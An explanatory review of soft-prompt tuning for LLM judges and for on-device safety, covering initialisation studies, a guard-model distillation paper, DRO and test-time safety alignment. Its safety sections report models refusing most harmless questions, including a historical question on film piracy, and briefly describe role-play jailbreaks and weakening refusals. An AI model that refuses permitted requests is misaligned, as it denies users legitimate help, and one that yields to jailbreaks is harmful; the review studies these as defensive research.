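### Learning the annotators' scale

The annotations come from FairBotBench, a collection of conversations between customers and the chatbots of online shops. Three people rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, with 5 as the best score on all three. The researchers used 9,615 English replies for training and 1,941 for testing.

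The target for each reply was the mean of the three ratings, rounded to a whole number. If the annotators gave 3, 3 and 5, the mean is 3.67 and the target is 4, which none of them chose. The soft prompt therefore learns the group's average and can't reproduce disagreements between annotators.

The four frozen models were Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion and 9 billion weights, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each combination of model and quality had its own soft prompt. The common setting was 32 virtual tokens, a learning rate of 0.03 and three epochs (passes through the training data). Since 32 was the longest of the four lengths tried, a longer soft prompt might have done better.

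In the main variant, called "Hybrid", the model receives the soft prompt and a written rubric that defines the five scores. The basic comparison is the frozen model with the same rubric and no soft prompt. A harder comparison gives the frozen model the longer guideline that the annotators used, instead of the rubric.

### Agreement before and after training

Janusko and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

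α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between the model's score and the human score for the same reply. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all these scores were paired at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

A strongly negative alpha can mean that the model ranks the replies backwards or that all its scores are at the wrong end of the scale. Suppose people rate half of the replies 4 and the rest 5, while the model gives every reply a 1. If disagreement is the squared difference between scores, Dₒ is 12.5, Dₑ is about 6.4 and alpha is −0.96. The study used an ordinal version, which measures the distance between two scores by how many ratings lie between them and gives an alpha of about −0.89 here.

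Both problems occurred before training. The Qwen models mostly gave scores of 1 and 2 for bias and toxicity, although human raters mostly gave toxicity scores of 4 and 5. Llama 3.1 8B partly inverted the toxicity scale, and reversing its scores would have raised alpha from −0.54 to 0.39.

With the Hybrid, alpha rose in all 12 combinations of model and quality. For the smallest Qwen model, it rose from −0.76 to 0.75 on bias and from −0.75 to 0.74 on toxicity. The average error fell in every combination, from a range of 0.89 to 2.64 points to a range of 0.35 to 0.82.

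Much of this improvement came from correcting how the models used the scale, which a better text prompt could also do. Prompting with the annotators' guideline alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's alpha on toxicity from −0.54 to 0.64. The Hybrid averaged 0.75 across seeds, about 0.11 above the guideline. It beat the guideline, which is the more informative baseline, for every model and quality.

Most of the tuned judges were also within one point of the human score more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because people's bias scores cluster around 3. A judge that always gave a score of 3 would often be within one point too, but its alpha would be close to zero.

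The tuned Qwen 9B agreed with people more closely than two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities. The tuned Llama 3.2 1B agreed less closely than either OpenAI model. But the OpenAI models received only the short rubric, and might also have improved with the guideline.

The researchers also trained soft prompts without a written rubric. Qwen 9B's alpha then rose by 0.03 to 0.08, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell on all three qualities, most of all on toxicity, where it dropped from 0.75 to 0.58. Qwen's small gains may come from how the answers were produced, because the version without a rubric always picked the most probable of the five digits, whereas the Hybrid had to generate its answer freely.

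### A random start or a sentence

The sentence used to initialise the soft prompt is an instruction to give a rating from 1 to 5. The rubric already contains this instruction, so the sentence adds little information, but it lets training start from vectors the model was already trained to process.

Janusko and colleagues trained each Hybrid with three seeds from both starts. The Llama models generally did better when the prompt started from the sentence. Qwen 9B did slightly better on all three qualities when it started from random numbers, and its results varied very little across seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.015.

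The random start failed in one case, Llama 3.2 1B on bias, where results varied widely between seeds and the trained soft prompt was no better than untrained random vectors. Starting from the text of a sentence instead produced a soft prompt that improved on the frozen model. This small model was still unstable on personalisation, where its standard deviation was 0.09 even with the text start.

For each of the 12 combinations, the researchers reported the better of the two initialisations, and the improvement in all 12 depends on this choice. They chose using the test data and a single seed. This can hardly have affected the result for Qwen 9B, but some of the reported gain for Llama 3.2 1B could be luck.

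The best start may also depend on the data being judged. On ToxiGen, the outside toxicity test, soft prompts improved all four models. Qwen 9B with the text start reached the highest alpha, 0.62, although random numbers had worked slightly better for this model on the shopping data. Only one soft prompt was tested from each start, so this is only a hint that the start that scores best on familiar data may not score best on new data.

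### Words, model size and length

Starting from words assumes that a good soft prompt lies somewhere near them. Lester and colleagues tested this in 2021 on five T5 models with between 77 million and 11 billion weights, using eight language-understanding tasks. They compared three starts:

- random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5
- the embeddings of words sampled from the 5,000 most common tokens
- the embeddings of the possible answers to the task, with common words in the remaining positions

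They expected the third to make the model more likely to give one of the permitted answers instead of other text. It worked best, and random numbers worked worst. The gaps were large in smaller models but disappeared at 11 billion weights. The sentence used for the judges contains the digits 1 and 5, so it is partly a start of the third kind. The failure of random numbers on a model with 1 billion weights also fits these results.

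Prompt length also mattered less in the largest model. Lester and colleagues tried 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 virtual tokens. Most models needed more than one, but gains beyond 20 were small. The 11-billion-parameter model did well with just one. Above 100 tokens, performance fell slightly in the larger models.

### Words from one person's life

Initialising the soft prompt from words still made a difference in a model with 8 billion weights. In *Parameter Efficient Tuning Allows Scalable Personalization of LLMs for Text Entry*, Tomanek, Cai and Venugopalan (2023) worked with a person who has ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, and types by moving their eyes. To save effort, the user types only the first letter of each word, and the model suggests whole sentences. For "siltr", the correct sentence was "sweet i love that robin".

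The researchers had already fine-tuned the model to expand abbreviations. They trained a soft prompt on 630 of the user's phrases and tested it on 224 others, counting a phrase as correct if it was among the first five suggestions. They compared five ways of initialising the prompt, with three runs of each.

| Start | Correct phrases | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 32.7% | 3.2 |
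| Common words from the model's vocabulary | 33.9% | 0.4 |
| Common words from the user's vocabulary | 32.6% | 1.6 |
| Names and concepts relevant to the user, such as "ALS" | 36.8% | 1.9 |
| Related but contrasting concepts, such as "Parkinson's" | 36.4% | 0.3 |

Initialising the prompt with the user's most common words worked no better than using random numbers. Specific words chosen by hand did help. Tomanek and colleagues suggest that the model is most uncertain about such words, and that starting from them makes them more likely to appear in its suggestions. But the contrasting concepts, which this user would rarely need, worked almost as well, so being close to the right topic may matter more than the exact meaning.

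Starting from the user's concepts beats starting from random numbers by 4.1 percentage points, or about nine phrases. The standard deviation for the random start is 3.2 points, so a lucky random run could match an average run from the user's concepts. The results suggest that choosing specific words helps, but three runs are too few to be sure.

Longer soft prompts trained less stably. The researchers tried 10, 25 and 100 virtual tokens and found that 10 worked best. They initialised the prompts randomly for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether good starting words would have made longer soft prompts more stable.

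Without a soft prompt, the model got only 22.5% of this user's phrases right, so every initialisation gave a clear improvement. The benefit was much less reliable when the model already did well. In a second experiment, Tomanek and colleagues trained soft prompts for ten film characters. Accuracy rose for four characters, stayed the same for two and fell for four. For one, it dropped from 61.9% to 47.6%, but the test sets were tiny, and this drop is consistent with getting three fewer sentences right out of 21.

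### Reducing the dependence on the start

Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Prompt Tuning*, changed how training adjusts the virtual tokens so that the start would matter less. During training, they passed each virtual token vᵢ through a small neural network φ and added the result to the original vector:

vᵢ′ = vᵢ + φ(vᵢ)

The frozen model receives vᵢ′. Training adjusts both the virtual tokens and the network. All the tokens share the network, so they no longer have to improve separately. Because the original vector is added back, the network only has to learn a correction to it. After training, the researchers store the final vectors and discard the network, so using the soft prompt takes no more computation than usual.

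They compared starting the prompt from random numbers with starting it from common words on four tasks, using a T5 model with 220 million weights and 10 virtual tokens. With ordinary prompt tuning, the average score was 65.2 from random numbers and 66.6 from words. Adding the extra network raised these scores to 68.1 and 68.9, and narrowed the gap from about 1.5 points to 0.8.

The average combines opposite changes. On a task called CB, the gap shrank from 4.5 points to 0.3. On another, RTE, there was no gap without the network, but with it, prompts initialised from words scored 3.1 points higher. CB has only 56 evaluation examples, so 4.5 points is two or three answers. Since the comparison also doesn't report the spread between runs, it is weak evidence that the method makes initialisation unimportant.

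There is better evidence that the network improves training in general. Even when the prompt started from random numbers, training with the network beat ordinary prompt tuning that started from words. On a larger T5 model, its average score over all eight tasks also varied by less than 2 points across learning rates from 0.01 to 10.

### Starting from a space

The idea of learning only a correction comes from residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Apple, applies this idea to the starting values by initialising every virtual token as the embedding of a single space character.

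They reason that a space does not change the prompt's meaning, so the model starts with its ordinary behaviour and training changes that behaviour only where doing so lowers the loss. Starting from task words changes the prompt immediately, and training may first have to undo any harm this causes. An extra space is still an extra token, however, and can affect the output slightly. Starting from a space also requires a vocabulary. Part of the model in their robot experiments had none, so the virtual tokens there had to start from random numbers.

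The researchers tested the choice of start separately in the comparison mentioned earlier, of five starts on nine object-detection datasets. They changed only the start and always inserted the virtual tokens between the image and the text. The scores below are averages on a scale of 0 to 100, from a single seed.

| Start | Average detection score |
|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 8.9 |
| Space character | 12.4 |
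| Random numbers | 9.9 |
| Words describing the task | 9.6 |
| Names of the objects to detect | 9.0 |
| Average of all word embeddings | 7.5 |

Initialising the prompt with the space token looks clearly best. It also beat the frozen model on all eight datasets where any method scored noticeably above zero. Like the space, the average of all embeddings has no particular meaning, but it did worst, so a start without meaning isn't enough. The space also has the advantage of being a real token that appeared constantly in the model's original training data.

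However, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* also tests the space start with two more seeds. Their average scores over the same nine datasets are 8.7 and 9.1, about the same as the 8.9 without a soft prompt. With each of these seeds, the space start beat the frozen model on only five of the eight datasets. On images of lacrosse, for example, the three seeds scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2, compared with 14.2 for the frozen model.

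The starting values can't have caused this variation, since every run began from the same space embedding. Repeating the evaluation of a finished soft prompt changed almost nothing, so the differences must arise during training, perhaps from the order of the examples. The other starting values were tested with only one seed. The 2.5-point lead over random numbers is smaller than the difference between two runs that began from the space embedding, so the experiment doesn't show which start is better.

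It also disproves the paper's claim that an initialisation that preserves the model's behaviour "can only improve". Training can still harm performance, and with only ten training images it often did. Longer prompts did more harm. On one dataset, eight virtual tokens reduced the score from 27.6 to 5.9.

### What each start assumes

Starting from random vectors requires no assumptions about the task, but training must then recover from an arbitrary disturbance of the input. There is evidence that it can for large models with plenty of examples, such as the T5 with 11 billion weights and Qwen 9B with 9,615 rated replies. The length of the random vectors may matter as well as their direction. Janusko and colleagues tested untrained vectors rescaled to the typical length of a word embedding, but didn't train soft prompts from them.

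Initialising a soft prompt with meaningful words relies on someone guessing roughly where a good prompt lies. The evidence for this approach is strongest in small models, where starting from random numbers can fail completely. There is also some evidence for it when there is little data and the vocabulary is unusual, as with the eye-typing user. However, a wrong guess may hurt performance. In the detection experiment, a prompt initialised with words describing the task scored 6.6 on the lacrosse images, less than half the frozen model's score, although this too was a single run.

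A neutral start makes sense when the frozen model's behaviour is worth keeping at first, as with a model that already does the task fairly well. It is less attractive for a judge that uses the toxicity scale backwards, because little of that judge's behaviour is worth keeping. None of these studies tried a space start on a judge, and the detection results don't yet give a reason to prefer it over the alternatives.

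If the results vary more between seeds than between initialisations, running several seeds is a better use of time than looking for the best initialisation. The resulting prompts can also be combined. Lester and colleagues trained five soft prompts for each task on their largest model and combined their answers by vote. This scored 91.3 on average, compared with 90.5 for a typical soft prompt and 91.0 for the best one on each task. The gain is small, and each input has to go through the model five times, but voting avoids having to pick a single run.

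### Traces of the start, and turning a soft prompt into text

The starting values can still be visible after training. Lester and colleagues found the words whose embeddings were closest to each trained virtual token. When a token had started as one of the task's answers, that answer was often still among its nearest words. After a random start, the answers also appeared among the nearest words, but for several tokens at once, so training must have moved some tokens towards them.

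In the detection experiments, the nearest words likewise stayed close to the starting space. Listing the nearest words can therefore show where a virtual token began rather than what it learned. When the researchers asked the model what its soft prompt meant, its answers usually referred to the space.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* describes a less direct way of turning a soft prompt into text:

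1. With the soft prompt attached, the model describes the objects to be detected in each training image.
2. The model condenses these descriptions into one written instruction.
3. The researchers remove the soft prompt and test the frozen model with the written instruction alone.

On 20 datasets, these instructions scored 12.5 on average, compared with 10.8 for a prompt containing only the object names. The same procedure without a soft prompt in the first step scored 12.2, so most of the gain came from asking the model to describe the images and summarise its answers. The soft prompt raised the score by an average of 1.9 points on ten datasets and lowered it by an average of 1.4 on the other ten.

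In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a soft prompt of ten virtual tokens to make a 2-billion-weight model add or multiply the numbers that followed. When they asked the model about these tokens alone, it produced fragments of unrelated scripts. When they included a list of numbers, as in training, it often named the right operation. However, with the soft prompt for adding single digits, the model answered correctly 96% of the time but often described the task as continuing a sequence.

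The researchers also tested whether the written instructions transfer to another model better than the vectors do. They moved both from Qwen3-VL-8B to the newer Qwen3.5-9B without retraining. The vectors beat the written instructions on 18 of 20 datasets, with average scores of 11.6 and 9.3. Another table gives 10.7 for the transferred vectors and 9.9 for the newer model without any soft prompt, so the size of the vectors' benefit is uncertain, and the written instructions may have given no benefit.

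## Safety: copying a guard model into a soft prompt

Companies also use judges called guard models to stop unsafe answers from reaching users. A guard model reads each question with the chatbot's answer and estimates whether the answer is safe. If it rates the answer unsafe, the software shows a standard refusal instead. This requires running two models, which is a problem on a phone with limited memory.

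In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) at Qualcomm, a maker of phone chips, trained 100 virtual tokens to make a single model behave like a chatbot and its guard together. They compared four training objectives, then compared soft prompts with LoRA and steering vectors. The soft prompts made small models considerably safer by the guard's standard. But one of the two best objectives also made the model refuse most harmless requests, and the main tests did not detect this.

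### The system to copy

The guard was Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion weights. For a question x and the frozen model's answer y, it gives a probability a that the answer is safe. The combined system then produces a response r:

- with probability a, r is the original answer y
- with probability 1 − a, r is the fixed sentence "Sorry, I cannot help with this matter."

For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, the guard raises the computation per generated token from 2.15 to 4.60 billion operations, while the soft prompt raises it only to 2.35 billion. Alfarra and colleagues' description of the guard system as needing twice the computation is true only of this model, the smallest. For the model with 3 billion weights, the guard adds 39% and the soft prompt 9%. The difference in memory is larger, with the guard adding 30 to 100% and the soft prompt less than 1%. The guard also has to wait for the complete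 answer, so the user can't start reading as the model writes.

The soft prompt has a harder task than the guard in one respect. The guard judges a finished answer, but a model with a soft prompt has to start answering or refusing straight away. Training must therefore teach it to recognise from the question alone when its usual answer would be unsafe.

### A loss with two targets

For each training question, the program lets the frozen model write an answer without the soft prompt and asks the guard for a. It then computes the following loss, where q is the probability that the model with the soft prompt gives to a complete response:

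L = −a · min(0, log[q(y) / a]) − (1 − a) · min(0, log[q(refusal) / (1 − a)])

The first term rewards keeping the original answer and the second rewards the refusal, with weights set by the guard's verdict. Suppose the answer has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, and the refusal has a total probability of 0.001. If the guard gives the answer a 99% probability of being safe, the first term is 11.0 and the second is 0.02, so training mostly preserves the answer. If the guard gives it a 90% probability of being unsafe, the terms are 0.9 and 6.1, so training mostly makes the refusal more likely.

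The minimum in each term acts as a cap. In the second case, once the refusal's probability reaches 0.9, its term is zero and no longer raises that probability. The soft prompt should make the model refuse as often as the guard would, but not more often.

The guard and the frozen model supply the labels and answers, so people don't need to write them. The researchers trained on 10,000 questions from BeaverTails, a dataset for safety training, in a single pass. The loss levelled off after about 200 iterations. Further passes did not improve safety on validation data and led to signs of overfitting. Training on 5,000 examples from ToxiGen also made the models safer, but by less.

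### What the bound guarantees

The loss comes from the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two systems' response probabilities are:

D = ½ Σ |p(r | x) − q(r | x)|

Here p is the guard system's probability distribution over responses, q is the copy's, and the sum runs over all possible responses. D is 0 for identical systems and 1 for systems that never give the same response. If the guard system refuses a question 90% of the time, the copy refuses it 70% of the time, and both otherwise give one identical answer, D is 0.2.

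Alfarra and colleagues prove that for any measure φ of a response with values between −1 and 1,

|average φ under p − average φ under q| ≤ 2D

For any yes-or-no measure, such as whether a response is unsafe or whether it refuses a harmless question, the copy's rate differs from the guard system's by at most the distance D. If D is 0.2, the copy's rate of unsafe responses could be at most 20 percentage points higher than the guard system's.

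This guarantee covers only copying, so if the guard approves a dangerous answer, a perfect copy gives that answer too. The guarantee is also useful only when D is small, and the study doesn't report D for its trained soft prompts. Even if the average distance were low on the training questions, it could still be large on a new kind of attack.

The training loss also can't be used to estimate D, because it comes from an upper limit that can be much higher than D. Suppose the frozen model has ten equally likely answers to a question, all of them safe, and the guard always approves. A soft prompt that changes nothing is a perfect copy with a distance of 0, but the upper limit is 0.9. The theorem gives a good reason for choosing this loss, but evidence that the copy is close has to come from tests.

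### Four training objectives

The main safety test was HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The safety score was the percentage of responses that a larger guard, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion weights, classified as more likely safe than unsafe. The smallest Llama model scored 71% alone and 99% with its guard. The total variation loss raised the scores of the 3-billion-weight Llama and a 2-billion-weight Gemma by 20%.

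The researchers compared this loss with three others:

- **KL divergence** is another measure of the distance between the copy and the guard system. Apart from a constant, its formula gives the same two terms without the caps.
- **REINFORCE** lets the model with the soft prompt write its own answer, then adjusts the soft prompt to make answers with a high guard score more likely.
- **Perplexity training** uses the ordinary next-token loss on the text of the dataset and doesn't involve the guard.

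They also measured how the soft prompt affected other abilities. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The last column gives the results of a separate test on harmless questions, which they ran only for the two distance-based losses.

| Training objective | Safety on HarmBench | IFEval | GSM8K | Harmless questions refused |
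|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | Baseline | 68.9 | 52.5 | 27.3% |
| Perplexity | Small gain at low learning rates, loss at high ones | 42.7 | 19.3 | Not measured |
| REINFORCE | Marginal gain | 70.7 | 54.9 | Not measured |
| KL divergence | Large gain | 67.7 | 45.1 | 84.6% |
| Total variation | Large gain | 65.4 | 48.5 | 36.1% |

Perplexity training caused the clearest harm. The model lost almost two thirds of its mathematics score without becoming reliably safer. The objective only trains the model to predict the dataset's text and doesn't distinguish safe from unsafe answers, so a lower loss gives no reason to expect more refusals.

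REINFORCE optimises the guard's score directly, but it barely changed the model's behaviour on HarmBench. One likely reason is that it learns only from answers the model itself writes. If the model seldom refuses a kind of question, training has few refusals to reinforce. The two distance-based losses use the refusal sentence as an explicit target, so they can raise its probability from the first step.

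Both losses reduced the mathematics score, total variation by 4.0 points and KL divergence by 7.4. That difference is small enough that another seed might change it. On the 1-billion-weight Llama, however, KL divergence did much more damage, lowering the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 20%.

Alfarra and colleagues also tried PPO, a more complex method related to REINFORCE. It raised the smallest model's safety score from 49.75% to 75.00%, but the starting figure was measured with an untrained soft prompt, whose random vectors had lowered the score from 71%. The gain over the model with no soft prompt was therefore about 4 points.

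Random starting values are therefore a particular disadvantage here, because they can disturb a chat model's existing safety training, which the new training must first restore. The study did not try starting from a written safety instruction.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused every request would score 100% on HarmBench. It would score badly on IFEval and GSM8K, but a model that refused only sensitive-sounding questions would not, because the prompts in those benchmarks, such as requests for a short essay or some arithmetic, rarely sound dangerous.

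An appendix includes a test of this on 2,000 BeaverTails questions labelled safe, with refusals counted by searching for typical refusal phrases. The frozen 3-billion-weight Llama refused 27.3% of the questions, the guard system 35.9%, and the soft prompt trained with total variation 36.1%. The last two differ by only four questions, which is good evidence that the soft prompt copied the guard's level of caution, although it may have refused different questions. The drawback is that the soft prompt led to about 177 more refusals of these questions than the frozen model.

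KL divergence raised the figure to 84.6%. This soft prompt had kept IFEval closest to the frozen model's score, so a researcher who checked only IFEval would have judged it the less harmful of the two. The two systems' refusal rates differ by 48.7 percentage points. If those rates reflect the models' probabilities, the theorem implies that the average total variation distance on these questions is at least about 0.49, so the soft prompt was not a close copy of the guard system.

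The missing caps in the KL loss may have contributed. Total variation stops pushing the model towards refusing a question once refusal is as probable as the guard requires, while KL divergence keeps pushing. But a model that perfectly minimised the KL loss would also refuse exactly as often as the guard system, so the formula alone can't explain the result, and training must have ended far from that minimum.

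The rule for choosing a learning rate may have made this worse. For each objective, the researchers kept the rate with the highest sum of safety score and MMLU accuracy. A second score is a useful precaution, since the random search over cultural settings had favoured a soft prompt that ruined the model's writing. But MMLU only compares the probabilities of the answer letters. A model that refuses most questions in conversation can still pick the right letter, so the sum rewards extra refusals. Subtracting the refusal rate on harmless questions would have penalised them.

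Two papers suggest that training towards a fixed refusal can make a model refuse harmless requests, although both trained models' weights rather than soft prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that models associate refusal with harmless wording that also occurs in harmful training requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the formulaic refusal statement, as distinct from the explanation after it, contributes significantly to false refusals. The Qualcomm loss uses a single refusal sentence with no explanation, so it may be especially prone to causing false refusals.

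Stopping training earlier might not prevent refusals of harmless prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked refusals while fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the model began refusing harmless prompts early in training. It would be better to measure refusals of both harmful and harmless questions at each checkpoint and use both measurements to choose one.

### LoRA and steering vectors at seven learning rates

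The total variation loss can train any small set of parameters, so Alfarra and colleagues also used it for LoRA and steering vectors. They set the rank of the LoRA matrices to 2 or 3 to match the number of values in the soft prompt. The steering vector was a single trained vector added to the output of layer 13. They trained all three at seven learning rates from 0.0006 to 0.003, on the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights.

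Soft prompts had the highest safety score at every learning rate on both models, sometimes more than 20% above LoRA. LoRA still improved on the frozen models. The steering vector made the smaller model slightly safer but made the larger one less safe than it was without training.

The researchers conclude that steering vectors lack the capacity for this task. That is plausible, but the steering vector they tested had only one hundredth as many trained parameters as the soft prompt. Several vectors at different layers might have done better.

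The comparison with LoRA has two weaknesses. The first is the choice of learning rates. The same rate can affect a soft prompt's vectors at the input very differently from LoRA's matrices throughout the model, so using the same rates for both methods doesn't make the comparison fair. The highest rate was only five times the lowest, and five of the seven rates were between 0.0006 and 0.001. LoRA's best rate may be outside the range tested.

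The other weakness is that the study reports only safety results for LoRA and steering vectors. It doesn't report their scores on IFEval or GSM8K, or how often they refused harmless questions. LoRA could have been less safe because it refused fewer requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The paper claims that soft prompts balance safety and usefulness better than LoRA, but it compares them only on safety.

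In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained soft prompts of 50 virtual tokens to make models imitate a safer model. The safety gains were comparable to LoRA's, but the soft prompts used about 200 times fewer parameters.

Training a model to copy safe responses doesn't guarantee a safer model, even with LoRA instead of a soft prompt. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes using LoRA to train three models on a commercial model's refusals of about 28,000 jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get around safety training. On a separate test, jailbreak success rates rose for all three models, by up to 16.6 percentage points.

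### More virtual tokens

Alfarra and colleagues used gradient descent to train soft prompts of 10, 50, 100, 150 and 200 virtual tokens on the 3-billion-weight Llama. They found that safety rose with length on both HarmBench and a collection of jailbreak prompts, whereas longer soft prompts had not helped in the cultural search.

They chose 100 virtual tokens as a compromise, because each one adds computation. But they did not report how the soft prompt's length affects mathematical performance or refusals of harmless questions. A longer soft prompt can copy the guard more closely, which would be an improvement, or it can make the model refuse more in general, and safety scores alone can't distinguish between the two.

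### How far the safety scores can be trusted

The guard used to train the soft prompt and the guard used to grade it belong to the same family. If both tend to flag certain topics, a soft prompt can raise its score by avoiding those topics, whether or not they are dangerous. Alfarra and colleagues therefore repeated the HarmBench test with Granite Guardian, a guard from another developer.

| Model | Frozen model | With soft prompt |
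|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 92.25% | 98.25% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 95.75% | 98.50% |

The improvement is much smaller when Granite Guardian judges the responses. Unsafe responses fall from 31 to 7 out of 400 on the smaller model, and from 17 to 6 on the larger one. The two guards also disagree widely about the frozen models, with Llama Guard rating 71% of the smaller model's responses safe and Granite Guardian 92%. Much of the headline gain may therefore come from responses that only one guard classifies as unsafe. People did not grade the responses, so we can't tell from this study which guard was closer to human judgement.

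In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how hackers distributed pirated films 25 years ago and how they overcame security measures. The frozen model begins a historical overview, while the model with the soft prompt refuses to give information about illegal activities. The paper presents the refusal as a success, but many people would consider this a reasonable question about history.

Results on jailbreaks are further evidence that the behaviour extends beyond the training questions, since the training data contained no adversarial prompts. Against a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to play an unrestricted character, the soft prompt raised the 3-billion-weight Llama's safety score from 37% to 77%. On the jailbreak collection, the gain was more than 5%. Almost a quarter of responses to the first jailbreak were still unsafe, and the researchers expect that an attacker with full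 access to the model could defeat the soft prompt.

All four models in the study had 1 to 3 billion weights, which the researchers compressed to 4 bits each so that the models would fit on a phone. The results are relevant to models that run on phones, but they don't show whether a soft prompt would add anything to a large current chatbot, whose developers have already trained it much more thoroughly to refuse harmful requests.

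### An earlier method that starts from a written safety prompt

With the Qualcomm loss, the guard's output determines which requests count as harmless. An earlier method, directed representation optimisation (DRO), instead used requests labelled harmful or harmless, and explicitly trained the model to refuse fewer of the harmless ones (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*).

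The researchers first studied ordinary written safety prompts, such as an instruction to be helpful while avoiding harmful content. These prompts made the models more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, without making them noticeably better at telling the two apart. The models' internal activations already separated the two well. For example, Llama 2 refused at least one in five harmless questions on the researchers' test when given its official safety prompt, compared with one in 25 without it. A question counted as refused if any of 20 sampled answers contained a refusal.

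To improve on this, Zheng and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate 100 pairs of questions that share a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They ran the questions through each model with and without written safety prompts, and recorded the activations just before the answer and how often the model refused. They then reduced each activation to four numbers and fitted a formula f that rises with the probability of refusal. The refusal direction is the direction in which f rises fastest.

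DRO initialises the soft prompt with the embeddings of a written safety prompt. For each question, it compares f under the current soft prompt with f under the original text:

Δ = f(with soft prompt) − f(with written prompt)

The loss is −log σ(Δ) for a harmful question and −log(1 − σ(Δ)) for a harmless one, where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, Δ is zero and the loss is 0.69 for both. If Δ rises to 2 for a harmful question and falls to −2 for a harmless one, both losses drop to 0.13. A second loss of the same form helps keep harmful and harmless questions distinguishable.

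A third term penalises changes to the activations outside the four chosen dimensions. Without it, training could improve refusals while destroying information the model needs to write a good answer. ADEPT's representation term prevents a similar collapse.

Zheng and colleagues compared DRO with prompt tuning on eight chat models with about 7 billion weights each. The prompt tuning used the models' own good and bad responses, and both methods started from the same text. The first three columns of the table show the average percentage of harmful requests that the models answered. The last shows how often, on average, a judge model preferred their answers to ordinary requests over those of an older OpenAI model.

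| Method | MaliciousInstruct | AdvBench | AdvBench with jailbreak | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 46.9% | 49.4% | 54.1% | 65.9% |
| Written prompt | 9.8% | 10.3% | 13.3% | 62.5% |
| Prompt tuning | 5.0% | 6.8% | 9.4% | 56.3% |
| DRO | 1.6% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 63.5% |

The written prompt accounts for most of the safety gain. DRO removed most of the remaining failures without making ordinary answers worse, and it reduced refusals of new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. But these questions came from the same procedure as the training questions, so they don't show how DRO handles more ambiguous requests.

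Ordinary prompt tuning improved safety on average but lowered the quality of other answers. It also made Llama 2 less safe, raising the share of jailbreak requests it answered from none with the written prompt to 27%. Average safety still improved because other models were much less safe to begin with.

Removing the third term lowered the preference score from 63.5% to 52.6% but left the models about as safe, as the term's formula suggests. The matched questions also mattered. When the researchers replaced the harmful questions with commands from AdvBench, safety on MaliciousInstruct stayed the same but the preference score fell to 59.0%. They suspect that the soft prompt had partly learned to distinguish commands from questions.

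A shorter starting text also worked less well. With it, DRO reduced answers to MaliciousInstruct from 18.3% to 2.3%, but the preference score fell from 62.6% to 59.6%. The starting text sets the number of virtual tokens in DRO, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the shorter one left too little capacity. But its wording was also less detailed, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of length and wording. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of optimisation could be misused to weaken refusals.

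### Copying a safer model instead of a guard

Arif and colleagues also started their soft prompts from words, but trained them to match a safer model's actual answers. The models they used had between 7 and 13 billion weights, so the method isn't limited to models small enough for a phone. A company might use such a soft prompt to fix a released model before the next version is ready.

Training has two stages. The first uses the ordinary loss to train the model to imitate the safer model's responses. The second, direct preference optimisation, takes pairs of responses to the same request and raises the probability of the safer model's response relative to the original model's. The researchers discard pairs if the difference in safety is small or if the preferred response is itself unsafe. They found that the first stage alone produced fluent text but improved safety only a little, while the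 second alone improved safety but made the text worse.

With both stages, the soft prompts reduced toxic text and gender bias to levels close to those of the safer models. A written prompt helped much less, but the one used for toxicity was only "Generate safe responses." The full safety prompts that Zheng and colleagues tested had a much larger effect, so a longer instruction would have been a fairer comparison.

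### Adjusting the embeddings of the user's own words

All these methods train one soft prompt and use it for every request. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) instead optimises the input embeddings separately for each request. It slightly changes the embeddings of the user's own words until the answer is safe, without adding virtual tokens, so there is nothing to store or reuse.

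The model first answers normally, and OpenAI's moderation service rates the answer from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm. If the highest rating h is below 0.1, the user gets the answer unchanged. Otherwise, the program adds eight different random disturbances U to the embeddings X and has the model answer again with each. It estimates the gradient as the average of

[h(X + μU) − h(X)] / μ × U

where μ sets the size of the disturbance. If a disturbance raises the harm rating, the estimate points towards it, and the program moves the embeddings the opposite way. It repeats this up to ten times.

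Like the evolutionary search for cultural values, this method needs only ratings of finished answers, but it combines the eight ratings into a direction. Averaging over random disturbances can also reveal a slope when the score changes in steps, as long as some disturbances are large enough to cross a step.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested five models with 1 to 20 billion weights on 2,000 disguised harmful requests. The moderation service flagged 218 of Llama 3.1 8B's answers before optimisation and none afterwards. Three other models also reached zero. Gemma 3, the smallest, went from 278 flagged answers to 59. The researchers conclude that the method strengthens a model's existing safety training but can't fully replace it.

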